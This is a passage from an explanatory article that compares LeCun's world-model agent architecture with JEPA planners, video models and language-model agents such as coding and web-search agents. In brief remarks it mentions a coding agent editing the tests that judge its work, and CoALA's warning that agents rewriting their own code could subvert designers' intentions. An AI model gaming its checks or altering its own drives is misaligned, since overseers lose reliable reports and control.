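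They did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, which has a different predictor. It encodes each frame separately, so its planner cannot use the encoder's ability to retain information about a box's contents across a clip.

### Video models that look away and back

Memory failures are easier to see in models that generate video, because a tester can turn the virtual camera away from an object and back. *MemoBench* (2026) did this with 360 clips, and no model scored above 0.6 on its measure of whether objects reappear. Some models had inflated consistency scores because they hardly moved the camera. *R2M-Bench* (2026) tests seven models and corrects for this by comparing each return to a view with two other pairs of frames from the same video.

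Things can also change while out of view. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that those that preserved a static scene well did not necessarily get such changes right, and that memory got worse with each further return to the scene. LeCun's world model would handle both cases by updating the entry for the unseen object. A system that stores old frames and copies them back can at best handle the static case.

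Developers have started to add explicit memory to these models. *Mem-World* (2026) adds it to a video model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. On 34 recordings from DROID, its 20-second predictions were closer to the real video than those of Cosmos Predict 2.5 and another earlier model. The actions came from the recordings, so this comparison measures how faithful the video is, not whether a robot would complete more tasks with Mem-World. These systems also differ from LeCun's design, because he didn't want the world model to generate video.

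### Explicit memory in JEPA planners

At least two JEPA planners from late 2026 have a component that their developers call a memory. The memory in *MemWM* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) looks more like LeCun's equations. It adds 10 key-value entries to LeWorldModel, matches the current state against the keys, and feeds the weighted sum of the values into the predictor.

MemWM succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across Push-T, Two-Room, Reacher and OGBench-Cube, against 85.8% for LeWorldModel and 89.3% for DINO-WM. Its largest gain over LeWorldModel was on OGBench-Cube, from 74% to 81.3%. Its average fell to 83.5% without the two loss terms that keep the entries distinct and evenly used.

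But training sets the keys and values, and the agent doesn't write to them during a task. Retrieval therefore depends only on the current state, so two identical drawers would produce identical memories. The entries seem to hold general knowledge about stages of a task, since one is most active when the agent approaches the T-shaped block and another when it starts pushing.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering*, built a memory that the agent does write to. It starts each episode empty and stores the encodings of images that the agent has actually seen, skipping any that are close to one already stored. The planner then minimizes

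*J*(*a*) + λ *J*(mean) ρ(*a*),

where *J* is the usual distance to the goal, *J*(mean) is its average over all the candidate plans, and ρ, between 0 and 1, says how close the plan's predicted end is to the nearest stored states.

If an agent is stuck behind a wall, and staying costs 10 while leaving costs 14, a planner without memory stays. With λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 for staying and ρ = 0.1 for leaving, the costs become 10 + 5.4 = 15.4 and 14 + 0.6 = 14.6, so the agent leaves. The method needs no training and adds about 25 milliseconds to each round of planning.

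| Task | LeWorldModel | With memory | H-JEPA | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 19.3% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 73.3% |
| Four rooms | 41.3% | 62.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 54.7% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| OGBench-Cube | 26.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 64.0% |

Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each pair of model and task, which could have inflated the gains. When they froze the settings and tried new tasks, all eight gains remained, although three of the four for H-JEPA were smaller. In seven of the eight cases, using the memory worked at least as well as giving the planner four times as many samples.

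This is a record of the past that an agent writes and uses while it acts, connected to perception, a world model and an actor, though here only in simulation. It covers a small part of what LeCun described. It holds the agent's own past states but not their costs. Only the planning cost uses it, not the world model, so it can't help predict what is inside a drawer. In the search for the key, it would at most discourage the robot from reopening drawers it had already tried.

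### One slot for each object

The closest match to the bottle example is outside the JEPA family. In *SCOUT*, Raj and Xiao (2026) built a planner for cluttered shelves, where the object a robot needs may be behind several others. From a few depth images taken at the front, the planner fills one slot per object with seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for the probability that the object exists. Some slots are for objects that no camera can see.

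The world model predicts, for each slot, a displacement Δ and a number *m* that is 1 if the action moves the object and 0 if not:

new position = old position + *m* × Δ.

Moving a box at the front leaves a hidden cup's slot unchanged, which is the selective update LeCun asked for. A language model suggests which objects to move and in which direction, and a tree search tries out the suggestions in the world model. In the main simulated tests, the robot looks at the shelf only at the start, so for up to 12 actions the slots are its only information about the scene.

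Raj and Xiao report that SCOUT had higher success rates than the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ and three other systems, and they also ran it on a real shelf. The comparison somewhat favours SCOUT. π₀.₅ normally outputs continuous movements from fresh images, but here it had to work without new images, and the testers converted its outputs into a few fixed moves.

A designer also chose the seven numbers used in SCOUT's slots, whereas LeCun wanted learned representations. The network infers hidden objects from the visible part of the shelf, not from memory of earlier views. The world model can't add or remove a slot, so SCOUT would have to observe the shelf again to detect a cup added halfway through.

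## Configurator: choosing subgoals and adapting the modules

SCOUT gets its suggestions about which object to move next from a language model. In LeCun's architecture, that choice belongs to the configurator, which sets up the other five modules for each task. LeCun gave it four jobs:

- prime perception, so that the encoder extracts what the task needs
- adapt the one world model to the predictions the task calls for
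- set the cost, by changing the weights of its terms or telling the critic which condition to check
- break a complex task into subgoals and set up the agent for each in turn

Suppose a robot has to fasten a bracket with a screw and a nut. While the robot searches a cluttered drawer for the nut, the configurator would tune perception to small metal parts and the world model to how loose objects shift when a finger pushes through them. The cost would fall once the gripper held the nut. Later, the same world model would have to predict how the nut catches on the thread, and the cost would measure whether the nut is on the screw.

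LeCun guessed that adapting a generic model of an environment to each task would mean changing only a small part of its parameters. He speculated that people can plan only one complex task at a time because they too have a single world model, and that a brain with room for many separate world models wouldn't need a configurator.

LeCun's suggested mechanism uses transformers, networks that process vectors, called tokens, by letting each one draw on the others. Adding a token that describes the task changes how the network processes the rest without altering its weights. This could handle the first three jobs. LeCun considered setting subgoals perhaps the most important job, but he left open how the configurator could learn to break down a task. A hierarchical planner's upper level also produces subgoals, but something must first give it a cost to minimize.

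### One network for many tasks

TD-MPC2's task code is a simple form of configuration, but unlike a sentence, it can't specify a task outside the training set.

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, built LAGO, in which a single JEPA predictor does two jobs. It takes the current state and a condition *c*, and the condition determines which job it does:

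*c* = A(*a*) + *m*₁ to predict the next state after action *a*,

*c* = L(*g*) + C(ρ) + *m*₂ to predict a subgoal for instruction *g*.

A, L and C are small networks, *g* is the output of a frozen text encoder for the sentence, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are learned markers for the two jobs. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, specifies how far through the rest of the task the subgoal should lie. During training, ρ is computed from demonstrations. If a recording has 101 frames and the starting point is frame 20, then frame 60 has ρ = 40/80 = 0.5. Both jobs use the same squared prediction error. The demonstrations need instructions but no action labels, and the recordings used to learn the effects of actions need no instructions.

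To plan, LAGO predicts *K* subgoals, at ρ = 1/*K*, 2/*K* and so on up to 1. It predicts each one directly from the current state, so errors don't build up from one subgoal to the next. The cross-entropy method then looks for the actions that minimize

Σₖ λᵏ softminₕ D(*ŝ*[h], *g*[k]),

where *ŝ*[h] is the predicted state after *h* steps, *g*[k] is a subgoal, and λ, at most 1, can give earlier subgoals more weight. The soft minimum is close to the smallest distance anywhere along the path. If a plan's distances from a subgoal are 9, 1, 4 and 16, it comes to about 1, while a cost on the final state alone would be 16. A plan can therefore pass a subgoal and carry on.

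Barbeau and colleagues report that LAGO beat both flat and hierarchical planners that had goal images. The largest gains came on long navigation tasks with curved routes around hazards, where LAGO's success rate was more than double that of a policy that imitated the same demonstrations. LAGO also beat planners that used a vision-language model to score how well a state fits the instruction, including one with perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

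LAGO shows that a one-sentence instruction can set a JEPA planner's targets, but it adapts its modules to the task less than LeCun wanted. The predictor doesn't receive the instruction when it predicts the effect of an action, so its predictions are the same whatever the task. The image encoder, a frozen DINOv2, doesn't receive it either.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) makes a smaller addition, a network that turns the current state and an encoded sentence into a goal representation without changing the world model. The planner also needs perception suited to the task. When the task was to push small objects as instructed, probes could recover neither the pusher nor the objects from plain LeWorldModel's representation, so the planner could not have used even a correct goal. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which H-JEPA also needed on DROID, made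 the representation about 1,500 times more sensitive to actions. This fixes the encoder once, during training, whereas LeCun's configurator would direct it to different things for different tasks.

### Subgoals at set intervals

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, subgoals from a learned higher level made a large difference on a real robot arm. But learned subgoals are usually spaced without regard to the stages of the task. H-JEPA and the method from Masip and colleagues use fixed strides, and LAGO spreads its subgoals evenly over the remaining time.

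Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds to pick up a cup and another 50 to carry it across a room. Four evenly spaced subgoals fall at 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds, when the cup is already in the gripper. The planner has to find the grasp on its own, which is the step that flat planners miss. Twelve evenly spaced subgoals would include one at the grasp, but most of the others would fall while the robot carries the cup, when the planner hardly needs them. A configurator that chose subgoals to suit the task would put one at the grasp.

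### Choosing skills by name

People can also define the stages themselves, as a list of skills, and have a planner or a language model put them in order. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc et al., 2026) does this with a JEPA world model of the LeWorldModel type. Each prediction covers a whole skill, such as moving a block to a free spot or stacking it on another. A separate policy turns the chosen skill into 256 motor commands for a simulated arm. The planner simulates sequences of skills and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal arrangement. The arm carries out the first skill in that sequence, and the planner then plans again.

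Hand-written rules state when each skill is possible and what it changes. For example, if a red block is on a blue one and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one, the planner's search excludes plans that start by moving the blue block, because the rules forbid moving a block that has another on top. They also state that moving the red block to the table frees the blue one.

The comparison included planners whose skills had no names or hand-written rules, and one that planned motor commands directly. Each level of difficulty had 100 tasks:

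| What the planner chooses among | Tasks of one skill | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Named skills with hand-written rules | 93–96% | 93–96% up to six skills, then falling |
| Learned codes for which object moves and where | 92% | Half to three quarters of the named skills' success, for two to five skills |
| Learned codes without that structure | 79% | 5% at six skills |
| Motor commands | 1% | 0% |

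Without the rules, the planner also considered impossible skills, and the named version did 10 to 47 percentage points worse. With the rules but no world model, choosing possible skills at random gave 0% at every length. The rules narrow the planner's options, but it needs the learned model to recognize a good sequence among them.

On tasks that need more than six skills, the search fails before the world model does. On a task that needed 14 skills, the model gave the best plan a cost of 7 to 20, against about 300 for random sequences. But the planner keeps only the 32 partial plans that look closest to the goal, and a plan that starts by setting blocks aside often looks no closer, so the planner drops it. Keeping 256 partial plans didn't help. This is the same problem as the dot behind the wall, but at the level of skills. Subgoals with their own costs might solve it.

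Matoses Gimenez and colleagues' system did not learn how to divide a task into skills. Even the versions without names trained on demonstrations already cut into complete skills.

#### A language model that orders the skills

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to choose the sequence of skills in *H-WM*, a different system from HWM. The model proposes skills, predicts which statements will be true after each one (for example, that the butter is in the drawer) and scores the partial sequences. A second network predicts the representation of the scene at the end of the next skill. The vision-language-action model π₀.₅ takes that representation as an extra input and moves the arm.

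They tested H-WM on five simulated tasks of five to seven steps, such as putting butter and a chocolate pudding into a drawer and closing it:

| Guidance given to π₀.₅ | Whole task completed | Share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 6.4% | 55.3% |
| Language model's plan in ordinary words | 26.8% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned model's skill sequence | 48.4% | 73.2% |
| Skill sequence and generated images of subgoals | 54.4% | 81.1% |
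| Skill sequence and predicted representations (H-WM) | 64.8% | 84.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the sequence, but the representations matter more on some tasks than others. In a task of putting a bowl, salad dressing and a pudding on a tray, the sequence alone reached 4% and the full system 42%. Representations also worked better than generated images, which fits LeCun's case against predicting pixels.

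H-WM also has a small network that checks after every movement whether the current skill is complete. It resembles a critic in LeCun's proposal, which the configurator would direct to measure how far the world is from a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" H-WM uses the check only to decide when to start the next skill. It doesn't search for movements that would satisfy the condition, since π₀.₅ maps images directly to actions.

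The language model learned to order the skills, but from heavily labelled data. For one of the two training sets, Huang and colleagues wrote classifiers to mark which statements were true and which skill was in use at every moment, then corrected the errors by hand.

Lee's Vision-Predictor-Action system has the most literal configurator. A small trained network takes the current state, the goal and the instruction, and outputs a token for one skill from a fixed list. The token goes into a JEPA predictor, whose forecast guides the network that generates the movements. With two cameras, the system completed 40.0% of 200 simulated episodes, which is below the published results of other methods on the same tasks. There was only one training run. The ablations varied the cameras and the number of movements the arm made before the next observation, so they don't show how much the skill selector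 contributes. Each task had a single goal image, so the tests never used the mechanism for moving from one subgoal to the next.

### System M

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) restates the configurator as part of a theory of learning. System A learns by observation, System B learns by action, and System M, for meta-control, connects the two to each other and to a memory of past episodes.

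System M is defined as a policy π(*a*ᵐ | *s*ᵐ). Its input *s*ᵐ is a few summary signals, such as prediction error, a face looking at the agent, or a low energy level. Its output *a*ᵐ opens or closes connections between modules, switches them between learning and acting, and gives them targets or rewards. If a robot's predictions about an unfamiliar hinge kept failing, System M could make it experiment with the hinge and train its world model on the results. When the robot was idle, System M could shut off the cameras and motors and replay old episodes, as happens in sleep. Dreamer also alternates between real and imagined experience, but on a schedule that engineers wrote.

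System M controls more than the 2022 configurator, because it determines what the agent learns from and when, as well as how the agent is set up to act. LeCun had asked how the configurator could learn its job, and Dupoux and colleagues answer that it shouldn't learn within an agent's lifetime. They propose a more rigid system, in which a fixed table determines when to explore, plan or act. An outer process modelled on evolution would find the table by adjusting the starting state of all three systems to improve a score measured over the agent's whole life. People would design only the score and the environments.

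They concede that a fixed System M may seem extreme, because people pick up new ways of learning at school, but they reply that a fixed controller can still route a teacher's words or gestures to the systems that learn. Computation is a harder obstacle, because one life gives the outer process only one data point. The process would need millions of simulated lives, each with its own training on millions of examples.

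None of this exists as a working system. Dupoux and colleagues call it a blueprint, report no experiments, and think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They list partial versions in existing work, including a 2017 controller that decided how much to simulate before acting based on the task's difficulty. *τ0-VLA* (2026) is a more recent partial version, built for real robots. Its upper policy chooses between something like Mode-1 and Mode-2, making routine decisions quickly and using a world model when a decision would benefit from checking the consequences.

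### Which of the four jobs a working system does

| Job | Closest working example | What the system learned | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime perception | TD-MPC2's task code | How the code should affect the state | The code, for tasks in the training set |
| Adapt the world model | TD-MPC2's task code, Lee's skill tokens | How the code or token changes predictions | The list of tasks or skills |
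| Set the cost | LAGO | Which states fit a sentence | The sentence |
| Choose subgoals | H-WM, LAGO | The order of skills in H-WM, intermediate states in LAGO | Labelled skills for H-WM, demonstrations with instructions for LAGO |

Each of the configurator's jobs has at least a partial example, and each example involves some learning. Nobody has built a configurator that sets costs by adjusting the weights of fixed drives, and the planners with several cost terms use hand-set weights. LeCun warned that elaborate changes to those weights could make the drives, including safety guardrails, hard to control, and he preferred to have the configurator adjust the critic.

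No single system does all four. TD-MPC2's code can affect perception, prediction and reward, but the agent sets no subgoals. LAGO sets subgoals and targets, but its perception and predictions about actions stay the same for every task. Feeding LAGO's instruction into its encoder and action predictor looks like a modest engineering step. Finding the stages of an unfamiliar task without labelled skills looks much harder. The closest results are the learned codes for blocks, which still depended on demonstrations cut into skills.

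LeCun also wanted the configurator to take input from every other module, so that a rising cost or a record of failed attempts could change the plan. LAGO's subgoals depend only on the current image and the sentence, so a robot that repeatedly fails at the same door will keep getting the same subgoals if the scene looks the same.

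## Whether language-model agents already have this architecture

H-WM uses a language model only to put a robot's skills in order. In a coding agent, a language model does almost everything, including reading the situation, picking the next action, keeping notes and judging the result. Such an agent may already combine the functions of LeCun's modules, even though nobody built it to his design.

### The loop of a coding agent

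A language model on its own takes in text and outputs text. An agent program connects it to tools, such as commands that read a file, edit it or run a program, and calls the model again after every tool result. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a formal version. At step *t* the model receives the latest observation *s*[t] and up to *H* earlier turns, writes out a thought, and then outputs an action:

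*a*[t] ~ π(*a* | *s*[t−H], *a*[t−H], …, *s*[t]).

The environment returns the next observation, *s*[t+1], and the loop repeats until the task ends.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that rejects 29 February as a date:

1. The agent runs the program's tests, which compare its output with known correct answers. One of 40 fails.
2. It finds the function that handles dates and reads that file.
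3. It writes a short plan and saves it in a notes file.
4. It starts a sub-agent, a separate series of model calls with its own empty context, to find out which other files use the function. The sub-agent reads 30 files and returns the names of three.
5. It edits the function and runs the tests again. Now two fail, because one of the three files relied on the old behaviour.
6. It repairs that file, sees every test pass, and reports back.

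The agent uses notes and a sub-agent because the model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to resend the history each time. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model processes 1,275,000 tokens over 50 turns. Sub-agents keep most of that text out of the main history. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) found that their system used about nine times as many tokens without its sub-agents.

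The table matches the parts of this agent to LeCun's modules:

| Module | Closest part of a coding agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The model reading tool output | The tools have already turned the world into text |
| World model | The model's expectation of what a command will do | Often unstated, and the agent usually just runs the command |
| Cost | Tests, error messages, a second model that reviews the work | They score what has happened, not what would happen |
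| Actor | The model call that outputs the next tool call | It usually proposes one action without comparing alternatives |
| Short-term memory | The context and the notes files | They hold text, not states paired with costs |
| Configurator | The system prompt, the written plan, instructions to sub-agents | People write much of it by hand |

Memory is the part of LeCun's architecture that language-model agents match most closely. An agent writes to its memory during a task and reads it before choosing an action, which most JEPA planners cannot do. A one-line note of which drawer holds the key would solve the problem of the three identical drawers.

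The configurator also has a fairly close match in language-model agents. LeCun suggested steering a transformer by adding a token that describes the task, and a prompt does this. The same weights can plan, write code or review it, depending on the prompt. The main agent writes the prompts for its sub-agents.

The tests are a poorer match for LeCun's intrinsic cost, for two reasons. First, they run only after the agent has acted, so in step 5 the agent didn't learn that its edit would break another file until it had made the edit. This is acceptable for a coding agent, which can undo an edit, but not for an agent that sends emails. Second, the agent can edit the tests unless somebody locks the files, and LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be out of the agent's reach.

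### CoALA and the modular reading

Researchers often describe language agents as a set of modules, and much of the vocabulary comes from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The paper's framework, CoALA, borrows from older systems such as Soar, a 1980s program that chooses actions with rules. When no action is valid, or several tie, Soar creates a subgoal to decide what to do. LeCun later gave the configurator a similar job.

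CoALA describes an agent by three things:

- **Memory.** Working memory holds what the current decision needs. Long-term memory holds past experiences (episodic), facts (semantic) and know-how (procedural), which includes both the model's weights and the agent's code.
- **Actions.** External actions affect the world. Internal ones retrieve from long-term memory, reason, or write something new to it.
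- **Decisions.** The agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one, carries it out and observes the result, then starts again.

This decision cycle has the same order as LeCun's Mode-2, and its evaluation step may include simulating an action's result with the language model. But CoALA makes evaluation optional. Of the five agents that Sumers and colleagues classify, only Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects. Three only propose, and the robot system SayCan only evaluates.

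CoALA also has no cost module. The value of an action can be set by a fixed rule, a trained network or the language model itself. Sumers and colleagues warn that an agent that rewrites its own code might subvert its designers' intentions. LeCun similarly worried about agents that could alter their drives, but he ruled out such changes, whereas CoALA allows agents to rewrite their code despite the risk.

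*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference on agent memory but criticizes it for updating facts and experiences by the same rules, even though it distinguishes between them. According to the paper, an agent should keep a fact until better evidence replaces it and let most experiences fade.

### Agents that predict before they act

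An agent that only proposes an action and runs it is in Mode-1. Several recent systems add the missing steps of Mode-2.

#### Seer: a trained simulator and a trained critic

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, built such a planner for agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. The agent's language model proposes several actions, say four different searches.
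2. A simulator, which is a second language model trained on 700,000 real tool calls and their responses, writes the response that each search would probably return.
3. A value estimator scores the history as it would look with each imagined response added.
4. The agent runs only the action that the search favours, adds the real response to its history and discards the imagined ones.

This is model-predictive control with text in place of representations. The value estimator is close to a critic in LeCun's sense, with the sign reversed. It learns from recorded research sessions, where the target for the history at step *t* of a session that ended at step *T* is

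*G*[t] = 0.95^(*T*−*t*) × *R*,

and *R* is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A history 10 steps from a correct answer has a target of 0.60, one 2 steps away has 0.90, and everything in a failed session has 0.

The simulator and estimator work with different agents without retraining. On GAIA, a test of questions that need tools and several steps of reasoning, the accuracies were:

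| Language model in the agent | Alone | Seer, 4 candidates | Seer, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 13.6% | 29.1% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 22.3% | 35.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% | 72.8% |

When Zhou and colleagues instead prompted the two small models to simulate and score their own actions, average accuracy over five tests did not improve (8.0% against 8.3% for the smaller model, and 13.9% against 14.2% for the larger). Small language models therefore did not come with a world model and critic good enough for planning, and these had to be trained.

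The simulator is useful but inaccurate. With four candidates, the smallest agent scored 23.3% when the estimator judged actions without any response, 29.1% with simulated responses, and 38.8% when the agent actually ran all four. The estimator is also unreliable at picking the single best action. Zhou and colleagues compared its choices with those of GPT-5.5, which had the correct answers. For the largest agent on GAIA with four candidates, the two agreed 25% of the time, the rate expected from choosing randomly among four different actions.

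Another November system, described in *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), uses Python code as its world model. One language model chooses actions, and a second maintains the code, which predicts the effect of every legal action. The framework shows each prediction next to its action and checks it after the step. If the predictions are wrong, the second model revises the code. LeCun likewise wanted an agent to correct its world model when a plan did not produce the predicted result.

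#### Looking things up before predicting

Simulation matters most where an agent can't undo its actions or try them on a copy. If several candidate plans ran at once in a company's live files and one deleted a document, it would be missing for the others. Li and colleagues' system therefore simulates whole plans and carries out only the best one. To predict what an action will return, a sub-agent may make up to six read-only queries to the live system. It can also run Python to compute an exact result, such as a document's contents after a text replacement.

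Reading step by step can save an enormous number of look-ups. Suppose the result of a refund depends on the customer's record, which names an account, which names a policy, which points to an exception. If each of *D* steps has *K* possible next items, a simulator that reads one item at a time needs at most *D* + 1 reads. One that has to choose all its reads in advance needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) × *K*ᴰ,

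where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the length of the answer in bits. With *K* = 10, *D* = 3, δ = 0.1 and β = 20, that is 4 reads against 850.

The success rates below are for GPT-5.4, which chooses the best of 16 simulated plans. The baseline predicts each result in one go from a prompt that describes the environment.

| Task | One-shot prediction | With read-only queries |
|---|---|---|
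| Customer service for a shop (τ-bench) | 10.5% | 77.2% |
| Everyday apps, hardest level (AppWorld) | 6.2% | 53.9% |
| Office work across three programs (OfficeBench) | 4.5% | 34.8% |

Li and colleagues attribute the baseline's weakness to missing information, since no model can predict the contents of a record it hasn't seen. The comparison therefore doesn't show that language models fail to understand what actions do. LeCun's world model is also supposed to estimate what perception missed. Here the agent looks up the missing information instead, which works for records in a database but not for objects in a closed cupboard.

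*MLE-World* (October 2026) does the same kind of prediction for machine-learning code. It trains a language model to predict a program's output, and the type of error if it fails, before the program runs. The training data include failed runs because the predictions are most useful to the search when a candidate program has bugs.

#### Training a language model to predict its environment

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what an environment will return. The recordings cover seven kinds of environment, including web search, command-line terminals, software projects and phone apps. On the team's own benchmark of 2,170 predictions, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 58.3. Search results were the hardest to predict, with a best score of 37.8.

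The team then tested whether this training makes a better agent. They gave multi-step tasks to a model that had learned to predict single responses, without calling any tools. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 42.2% to 47.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. In turns where its reasoning contained an explicit prediction, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

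One task shows how such a prediction can help. A mail server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. The trained model predicted that changing the routing settings would not help, because the server checks recipients before routing, so it changed the recipient list instead. The untrained model had the order backwards and ran out of time.

The Qwen Team compares this to LeCun's architecture because one model both predicts and acts. The prediction accuracy supports part of the comparison, but it doesn't prove that better prediction caused the better scores. The same training also gives the model practice reasoning over long texts, which would help an agent anyway.

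An agent can also use prediction only during training. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses predicted results only to train the critic, and the policy then acts without them. Dreamer 3 also uses predictions in training but not when choosing actions.

### What these agents lack

Most language agents do not minimize a cost over predicted states. According to *WMLLM* (2026), existing systems mostly use prediction to aid evaluation or planning, not to constrain the choice of action directly. Seer is an exception, but its value estimator measures only progress towards a correct answer, so it has nothing like a fixed drive or a safety rule.

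Text and tool calls are discrete, so gradients cannot flow from the result of an action back to the words that described it. LeCun made every module differentiable so that they could. The agent's parts are also not trained together for their roles. Seer's simulator and estimator are trained separately, and the agent's own model stays frozen.

Language-model agents often try an action in the real environment instead of simulating its result. In the date example, the agent ran the tests three times and never needed to predict their outcome. LeCun's first question in 2022 concerned situations where trials are expensive or dangerous, so an agent that learns the consequences of an action by taking it does not solve the problem he raised.

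### LeCun's objection and the evidence since

LeCun objects to more than the form of the modules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes to him the view that language models of this kind lack a world model in principle, and calls the matter contested. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that a pure language model can't predict the outcome of an action and plan with it. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and have a second network pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and says such a system is no longer a pure language model. He wants the search to take place in an abstract representation, not in words.

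Language models can predict some consequences: in the Qwen Team's measurements, about 70% of the model's explicit predictions on Terminal-Bench were right even before the special training. Such predictions may still be too unreliable for long plans. If each prediction is right 78.3% of the time and errors are independent, five in a row are right 29% of the time. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that ordinary training does not guarantee reliable predictions over long sequences or under unfamiliar interventions.

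#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

capped at 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Reasoning between moves costs nothing. The test therefore punishes trial and error and rewards working out the effect of a move before making it, which LeCun says language models can't do.

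When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September in the foundation's standard set-up. If Astra solved every level and was equally efficient on each, it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also have played some levels perfectly and failed others.

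Memory accounts for some of the progress. In the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which set the 7.8% record, the model's reasoning disappeared after every move. When OpenAI ran it with settings that keep the reasoning and summarize old context, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a tripling to the settings, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two tests probably differed in other ways too. Astra's score also depends on the set-up. The news site EconoTimes reported on 28 October that Astra reached 99.9% with what the foundation calls a Provider Adapter. Agents evidently gain a great deal from a working short-term memory, as LeCun's design would suggest.

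These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't foresee what their actions will do. They are weaker evidence against another of LeCun's claims, that such a model must be trained for each kind of situation and fails in any other. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The model's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

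Hand-built additions to a model can fail on tasks they were not written for. With a set-up that people had written for one known ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A program that supplies the missing modules for one task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has them in general.

The games have simple two-dimensional screens, but LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, where the older evidence supports him. Fung and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision-language models still invented impossible or wrong steps when planning long physical activities, although they did better than text-only models.

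#### Longer tasks

Li and colleagues' results show how prediction holds up as office tasks spread over more programs. These are success rates when each model picks the best of 16 simulated plans:

| Language model | One program | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 63% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 72% | 75% | 42% |

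Success drops sharply for all three models at three programs. Some failures come from poor proposals, and some from wrong predictions. When Li and colleagues drew four predictions for each step and combined them, success rose towards the level the same agent reached by trying its plans for real, so simulation error clearly explains part of the gap.

### The functions and the form

There is a good case that language-model agents have the functions in LeCun's architecture, which is a separate question from whether they have them in the form he proposed. Seer combines a proposer, a world model, a trained critic and a memory in one working agent, and a coding agent adds subgoals and instructions that change with the task. No JEPA planner combines as many of the six functions. But the functions are unevenly developed, and an agent that simply alternates between model calls and tool calls has only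 a weak version of the world model and the cost module.

A sceptic can point out that language-model agents predict text, choose discrete actions and have separately trained parts. Defenders have answers to the first two objections. LeCun's argument against predicting raw observations concerns video. He grants that the problem is much smaller in language, because the number of possible words is finite and a model can assign each a probability. The same applies to an agent that works on files and commands. Discrete actions make it hard to plan with gradients, but most JEPA planners that have moved real robot arms don't use gradients either. They sample actions and keep the best, which is similar to generating candidates and selecting one.

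The sceptic can reply that text also contains details nobody can predict, such as process numbers and timestamps. The Qwen Team had to tell its judge which parts of an output must match exactly and which need only look plausible, a distinction that a JEPA encoder is supposed to learn by itself. Some developers of language agents have also turned to more abstract prediction. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes simulating dense, low-level feedback word by word as computationally intractable, and has the agent look ahead in an internal, more abstract form. A JEPA planner that samples actions also still compares predicted states with a goal, whereas most language agents do not predict states.

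The disagreement matters most when an agent has to commit to an action without a trial run. A software agent can learn most of what it needs to know about the present by reading the live system first, as Li and colleagues' agents do, but a robot carrying a full cup past a rolling ball has no database to query for that information.

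## The forecast that world models would replace language models

LeCun thinks that a robot carrying a full cup past a rolling ball needs a world model and that a language model isn't enough. He has also made the broader forecast that systems built around world models will take the place language models now hold in AI. He has repeated this forecast since 2022, often without giving a date, and he hasn't always meant the same thing by it.

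### What he predicted, and by when

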